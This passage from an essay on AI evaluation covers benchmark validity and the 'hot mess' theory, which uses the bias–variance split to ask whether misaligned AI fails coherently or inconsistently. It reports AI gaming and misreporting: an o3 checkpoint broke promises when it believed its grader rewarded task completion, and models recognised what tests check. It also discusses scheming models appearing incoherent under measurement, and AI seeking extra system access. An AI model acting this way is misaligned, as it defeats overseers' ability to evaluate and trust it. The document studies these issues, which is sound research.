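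In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, the model predicts from a person's race, sex, age and education whether the person earns more than $50,000. The benchmark penalises differences between groups in the predictions. A model that has learned more about actual inequality may make predictions that differ more between groups, and so score worse. This could be why scores on the benchmark correlate negatively with scores on tests of knowledge.

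A safety benchmark may be useful even if its scores correlate with capability, because more capable models may be safer in some respects, since they make fewer mistakes. But a company can't cite a higher score as evidence that its safety research worked if a larger model would have got the same score without that research. The obvious remedy is to compare models of similar capability, or one model before and after safety training. Even then, a model may score well because it recognises what the test is checking, which later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 did more often than earlier ones.

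Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often gave inconsistent results. Correlations among tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content were frequently near zero or negative. The tests aren't necessarily bad, because safety may be a collection of different things that people care about. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, that don't have to correlate for the total to be useful. But if safety is such a collection, a model that passes one test may fail another with the same label.

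### When the score becomes the definition

Branford and Kraft (2026) describe in *The Benchmark Trap* how a widely used score can become the accepted truth about a property. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that uses an automatic service called Perspective to rate how toxic a text is. Despite its known biases, Perspective became a standard way to classify toxic language, and larger collections of tests adopted it. Researchers who rely on it can easily start to treat "toxic" as meaning "rated toxic by Perspective".

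A benchmark can lead to reification without any factor analysis. Developers compare versions of a model by their scores and keep the one that does best. If they then check its toxicity with the same scorer, the result will look like a success even where the scorer is wrong. Only people who judge toxicity another way would notice the problem. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in companies' recent model releases, so a company could easily report progress on bias when its models have mostly become better at reasoning.

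Benchmarks can also have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models with "high impact capabilities", which regulators are supposed to assess with technical tools that include benchmarks, so a disputed label can affect which models face those duties.

Branford and Kraft conclude that poor construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". This goes too far, because a badly labelled benchmark can still help predict how models will do on other tasks.

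### Prediction without a real quantity

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested structure and prediction on the same data and got conflicting answers. Zhu took scores on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026. Four were "economic", meaning they imitated paid work or multi-step tasks that require tools. The main analyses used 96 configurations (each a model with a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

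Zhu used the structural test to look for a separate economic factor. Under the rule fixed in advance, the data supported only one factor for all twelve benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance and correlated closely with the models' release dates. Adjusting every score for release date reduced this share to 59.6%, but with so few models the drop could be due to chance.

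For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This gain was small, but its statistical interval excluded zero. The gain appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, and reversed with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved predictions for most of the other eight benchmarks, so the average lost information about the whole set, not just about economic tasks.

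An average of several tests can predict another test well even if there is no general ability. In Thomson's example, the average of nine tests would explain 45% of the variance in the tenth, though the tests share only scattered processes. The benchmarks in Zhu's data correlate more strongly, at 0.79 on average. If each benchmark drew on a random 79% of many independent processes, they would correlate at about that level, and the average of eleven would explain about 77% of the variance in the twelfth. Zhu found about the same percentage, so prediction this accurate can't distinguish Spearman's theory from Thomson's.

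This gives defenders of a single index a good answer to the charge of reification. They can say that the index summarises a stable pattern and is useful whether or not any part of the network corresponds to C. Several uses require only that the pattern be stable. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value back into an expected score on each benchmark, so evaluators can estimate results for tests that nobody has run. They can also use the index to compare models that took different tests and, when time is short, to decide which models to examine first.

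These uses depend on the pattern continuing. A developer could break it by training a specialised model, or by preparing a model for the benchmarks in the index. The index also doesn't define what level of performance is good enough. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them led the index.

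### How fast capability is growing

Claims about the pace of progress require more from the index than accurate prediction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the index, proposes using that method to detect a rapid acceleration, such as might occur if AI systems took over AI research. Epoch AI has since reported that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, and that the change came in April 2024.

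*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point on the index comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Suppose the best index score rises by 7 points in one period and by 14 in the next. Someone could stretch the lower part of the scale until the two gains were equal, then redraw every benchmark's curve to match. The new scale would predict the same benchmark scores, but progress would look steady.

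The objection is correct, but it doesn't make every claim about acceleration arbitrary. Smoothly stretching the scale might remove a gradual speed-up, but it would not remove a sudden break in the trend. Researchers can also look for the same change in other units. The evaluation organisation METR estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Epoch AI found that this measure also sped up, growing 40% faster from October 2024. Two measures that speed up within six months of each other are better evidence than one, especially since task length has a meaning outside the statistical model.

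The strongest claims need evidence that a shared ability exists. One such claim is that a model with a high index value must be able to do a dangerous task that nobody has tested. A high value can be a reason to test for that task urgently, but a low value would not justify skipping the test, because a specialised model could be dangerous in one field and mediocre elsewhere.

### Benchmarks before capabilities

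The history of benchmarks fits Gigerenzer's account quite well in that the tool came before the theory. Kearns traces the custom of judging AI systems on shared test data to the late 1980s, when the US military research agency DARPA adopted it. At first, a score meant accuracy on that kind of data. Researchers began to treat scores as signs of capabilities like those of a mind only after language models became useful for many tasks, long after the tool was entrenched. The idea of a single general ability has a different history. Spearman introduced his theory and the beginnings of factor analysis together, and AI researchers took both from psychology. As with fitted utilities, the method mainly supplied numbers for an idea that people already had.

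Researchers who read leaderboards every day may find it natural to think that one model simply has more capability than another. Nobody seems to have tested whether this habit makes them more likely to believe in a general ability.

Much of the theory's structure comes from the tools. The single capability corresponds to the one C in the formula, and named capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge to categories of benchmark that Desai and colleagues could hardly tell apart. Training could explain some of the match, because developers work towards popular benchmarks. But if they train for all of these benchmarks, the scores will rise together whether or not the skills are related.

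The search for a common scale also affects which models researchers include in their data. Epoch AI leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%. This is sensible for estimating C, but it excludes systems like AlphaGo, which are good at only one thing and would weaken the correlations. The general factor therefore describes models that developers built to be generally useful, and is much weaker evidence about what kinds of AI are possible.

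Educational testing brought its own assumptions, because examiners usually test large numbers of separate people who haven't seen the questions. AI models come in families with similar training data, and a leaderboard may list the same model several times with different settings. Developers may also have trained the models on questions much like those in the test. Desai and colleagues allowed for the families when they calculated their margins of error, and Zhu repeated the main tests with one entry per model, but neither correction can show what a model was trained on.

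The independent evidence is thin because most studies compare finished models that differ in many ways at once. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for and checking whether it follows the general pattern. But it is hard to know which benchmarks are unusual when companies don't disclose their training data. Developers could run a better experiment by training copies of one model, each on a different skill, and testing each copy on everything else. If practice at chess or contract law raised scores on other tests generally, that would be evidence for a shared ability. If each copy improved only at what it had practised, the general factor would probably come more from developers' decisions to train for many skills at once.

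## The bias–variance split as a theory of misaligned behaviour

Two AI models with the same benchmark score can fail in different ways. One may repeat the same wrong answer to a question, while the other gives a different wrong answer on each attempt. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. In 2026, researchers, several of them at Anthropic, used this distinction to ask whether advanced AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently.

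### A scale that reads heavy

Suppose a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too heavy on average, and its readings scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 1 kg. Its bias is 2. Its variance, the average squared distance from its own average reading, is 1. The average squared distance from the true weight is then 2² + 1 = 5. In general, for a fixed true value,

error = bias² + variance.

Statisticians use this identity to choose between estimators. A second scale with no bias and a standard deviation of 3 kg has an error of 9, so the first scale is better for a single weighing. The second is better for averaging nine readings, because averaging cuts its variance to 1 but doesn't reduce the first scale's bias. In machine learning, researchers usually apply the identity to a training method by retraining a model several times and measuring how much its predictions change.

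The bias may come from a worn spring. Nobody would infer from it that the scale has a goal.

### The hot mess theory

In an essay, the machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Many arguments about catastrophic AI assume that a superintelligent system would pursue one goal relentlessly. Sohl-Dickstein replied that people, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, are a "hot mess" who change their goals and undermine themselves.

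To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with a background in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, people and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot.

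Commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that the survey had measured opinions, and that a thermostat may seem coherent only because it is easy to describe. One of them argued that incoherence doesn't make a powerful agent harmless, since people are less coherent than amoebas but routinely kill them with bleach.

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein restated the theory in statistical terms, predicting that when a superintelligent AI does something unwanted, variance will account for more of the error than bias.

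### Thirty answers to one question

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the footnote into a measurement, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They did not retrain anything. They gave the same model each task at least 30 times, changing the random seed and, in the academic tests, the example questions in the prompt. They then split the error on each task and defined

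error-incoherence = total variance / total error.

This theory treats bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective and variance as incoherence. The share of error due to variance ranges from 0, where every error is systematic, to 1, where every error is inconsistent.

Their main results use a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities, but squared error gave similar results and is easier to follow. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct, so the ideal answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). If a model always picks B, its answer is (0, 1, 0, 0) and its error is 1² + 1² = 2, all of it bias. If a model picks B, C and D equally often, its error is also 2 on every attempt, but its average answer is (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), so its squared bias is 1 + 3 × (⅓)² = 4/3. The remaining 2/3, a third of the error, is variance.

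| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B, C or D, equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Any option, equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A in 90% of runs, B in 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Always gives each option a 25% probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0% |

### Length, difficulty and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 programming problems (SWE-bench) and questions about an AI's own wishes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected.

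The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions a model reasoned about for longer, across all the models and tasks. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the team also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but variance's share was substantially higher in the longer one. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered the share for every model except Sonnet 4.

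The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. The share of those errors due to variance fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The share also rose on the hardest MMLU questions for Gemma 3, but not for Llama 3. Overall, reasoning length predicted the share better than model size did.

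Hägele and colleagues used a synthetic experiment to test whether a network learns the right objective before it learns to pursue that objective reliably. They trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks had much less bias but only somewhat less variance, and the researchers concluded that networks learn the objective first.

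The variance here comes from differences between starting points, unlike the variance they measured in language models. The networks always chose their most probable output, so each would repeat the same path from the same start. If the starting points were spread evenly around the lowest point, a network that never moved would have almost no bias and nearly all its error would count as variance, yet it would be odd to say that it had learned the objective.

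### Errors without goals

Each row of the table can describe very different systems. A model may always pick B because its training data contained a common textbook mistake. Its error is then pure bias, but it comes from a wrong belief rather than a wrong goal. The model in the last row always reports that it has no idea, and the split counts this honest uncertainty entirely as bias.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose B, C and D are three ways for an AI to avoid being switched off. A model that picks among them at random is pursuing one goal by varied means, yet a third of its error counts as incoherence. If the researchers had recorded only whether the answer was safe, the same behaviour would have no variance. The share of error counted as incoherence therefore depends on how finely the researchers divide the outcomes.

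Variance's share of the error also depends on how often the model fails. If a model picks the wrong answer, B, in a proportion p of its attempts and the right answer, A, in the rest, its error is 2p and its squared bias is 2p², so variance's share is 1 − p. As p shrinks, the share approaches 100%, even though the mistake is always the same. A model that sabotaged one run in a hundred, in the same way each time, would count as 99% incoherent. Hägele and colleagues write that the share separates the type of error from its rate, but for a single question it doesn't. This problem can't explain their main finding, however, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, and in this example more frequent errors would lower the share.

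The calculations also assume that every answer key is right. If a model always gives the true answer to a question whose key is wrong, its error on that question would count entirely as bias. Larger models make fewer real mistakes, so wrong keys would account for more of their remaining errors. This might partly explain why variance's share of error falls with model size on easy questions.

### Critics and replies

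In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argued that the paper gives "incoherence" a technical definition but draws conclusions from its ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely "incoherent" by that definition but hardly ever fails, and RobertM saw no reason why it could not pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also thought the abstract overemphasised the few cases in which variance made up a larger share of the error in larger models. For Gemma 3, that share fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

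One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The team then revised its blog post, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still has the old word.

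A second reply defended the paper's substance. RobertM had complained that the paper assumes away schemers, but the reply argued that a schemer would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would show up as bias. It also argued that trends measured in small systems often continue in much larger ones and are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

In another comment, RobertM argued that a schemer could look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it. This is the stronger position. The trends may well continue in larger models, but they are trends in ordinary mistakes. A schemer has little reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly on purpose, so the variance of its errors on GPQA would not be evidence of its plans.

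*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about reasoning length. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long chain can make more of them look plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The cause is therefore uncertain, but the pattern remains and a developer can still use it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a GPQA question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, as it is when averaging repeated readings from a scale. Averaging is much less useful for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

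Other researchers have found similar patterns without mentioning goals. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by four models. On tasks where a model took at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% where it took four or more. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) separates tasks that a model always fails from tasks that it sometimes fails, and attributes many of the occasional failures to a gradual drift away from the sequence of tools that usually works. These results describe reliability, and the findings of Hägele and colleagues hold up well if we read them the same way.

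A model can also be incoherent within a single attempt, which the split doesn't measure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, among failed agents, 0.43% of those with the least dense reasoning contradicted themselves, compared with 1.89% of those with the densest. The direction agrees with the hot mess theory, but the correlation was very weak (0.04).

### Telling accidents from schemes

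Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. In their example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. They divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. If the objective is faulty, they expect the second gap to dominate as models improve, so they recommend more research on reward hacking. They believe their own tasks had no serious fault of this kind, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

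The prediction about accidents has some direct support, because long tasks produced less consistent errors. The evidence against hidden goals is much more indirect. In a comment on RobertM's post, David Johnston argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal would usually know its best action and repeat it, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against such a goal. Another commenter replied that the best strategy is often to randomise, as in many games.

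We can learn little about a model's motives from the split, as an experiment on OpenAI's o3 by Højmark and colleagues shows. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, but in only 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If we treat the runs as repeats of one question with honesty as the right answer, variance accounts for 13% of the error in the first condition and 91% in the second. Using the split, we would classify the first set of failures as misalignment and the second as accidents, although the same model produced both, probably with the same tendency to follow its grader. The researchers found that tendency by changing the model's beliefs, and could not have found it by repeating runs under a single belief.

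*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes other interventions. A model may do harm because it has lost track of something it read earlier, because it never looked for the relevant facts, or because it knew the facts and chose badly. Researchers could repeat the forgotten information just before the decision, or let the model ask for more. If the model still did harm after both, that would suggest a problem with its values.

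The reminder might also alert a scheming model that someone is checking, so passing this test would not prove that the earlier failure was an accident. Researchers could also vary what the model stands to gain from its errors. If they suspect that it is trying to get more access to a computer system, they could make one error lead to more access, then make a different error do so instead. If the errors are accidents, neither should become more common when it leads to more access.

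### The five questions

Machine learning researchers were using the bias–variance split in the 1990s, long before Sohl-Dickstein published the hot mess theory in an essay that mentions the split in a footnote. But the essay argues mainly from the behaviour of people, organisations and language models, so the split may have made the idea more precise rather than inspired it. There is little evidence about how widely researchers accept the theory. ICLR accepted the paper, but many readers on the alignment forum LessWrong rejected its conclusions, objecting more to what its terms meant than to its mathematics.

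The theory borrows its structure from the bias–variance identity, which divides all error into two parts. The theory divides misaligned behaviour into two matching kinds. Because the two parts always add up to the whole, the theory has no separate place for a wrong belief or honest uncertainty, and both fall under misaligned goals. Training can't explain the match, since the split is a tool for measuring error.

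The theory has led researchers to collect useful data. Running each question 30 times can show whether a failure will happen again, unlike running it once.

The main inherited assumption is that a system's average answer shows what it is aiming at. Quetelet made a similar assumption about the average man. But a model that picks B, C and D equally often has an average answer that it never gives. Measuring bias also requires a correct answer, so Hägele and colleagues could measure only the variance of open-ended answers about AI safety. Hidden goals are most likely to matter in open-ended situations like these, where bias is hardest to define.

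Independent evidence supports the claim that AI agents are often unreliable, but there is much less evidence that this makes a hidden goal unlikely. The 2023 survey ranked coherence without using the bias–variance split, but its rankings were the opinions of only six people. The interventions on beliefs, reminders and incentives would be a better test, but nobody seems to have applied them to the failures that Hägele and colleagues collected.
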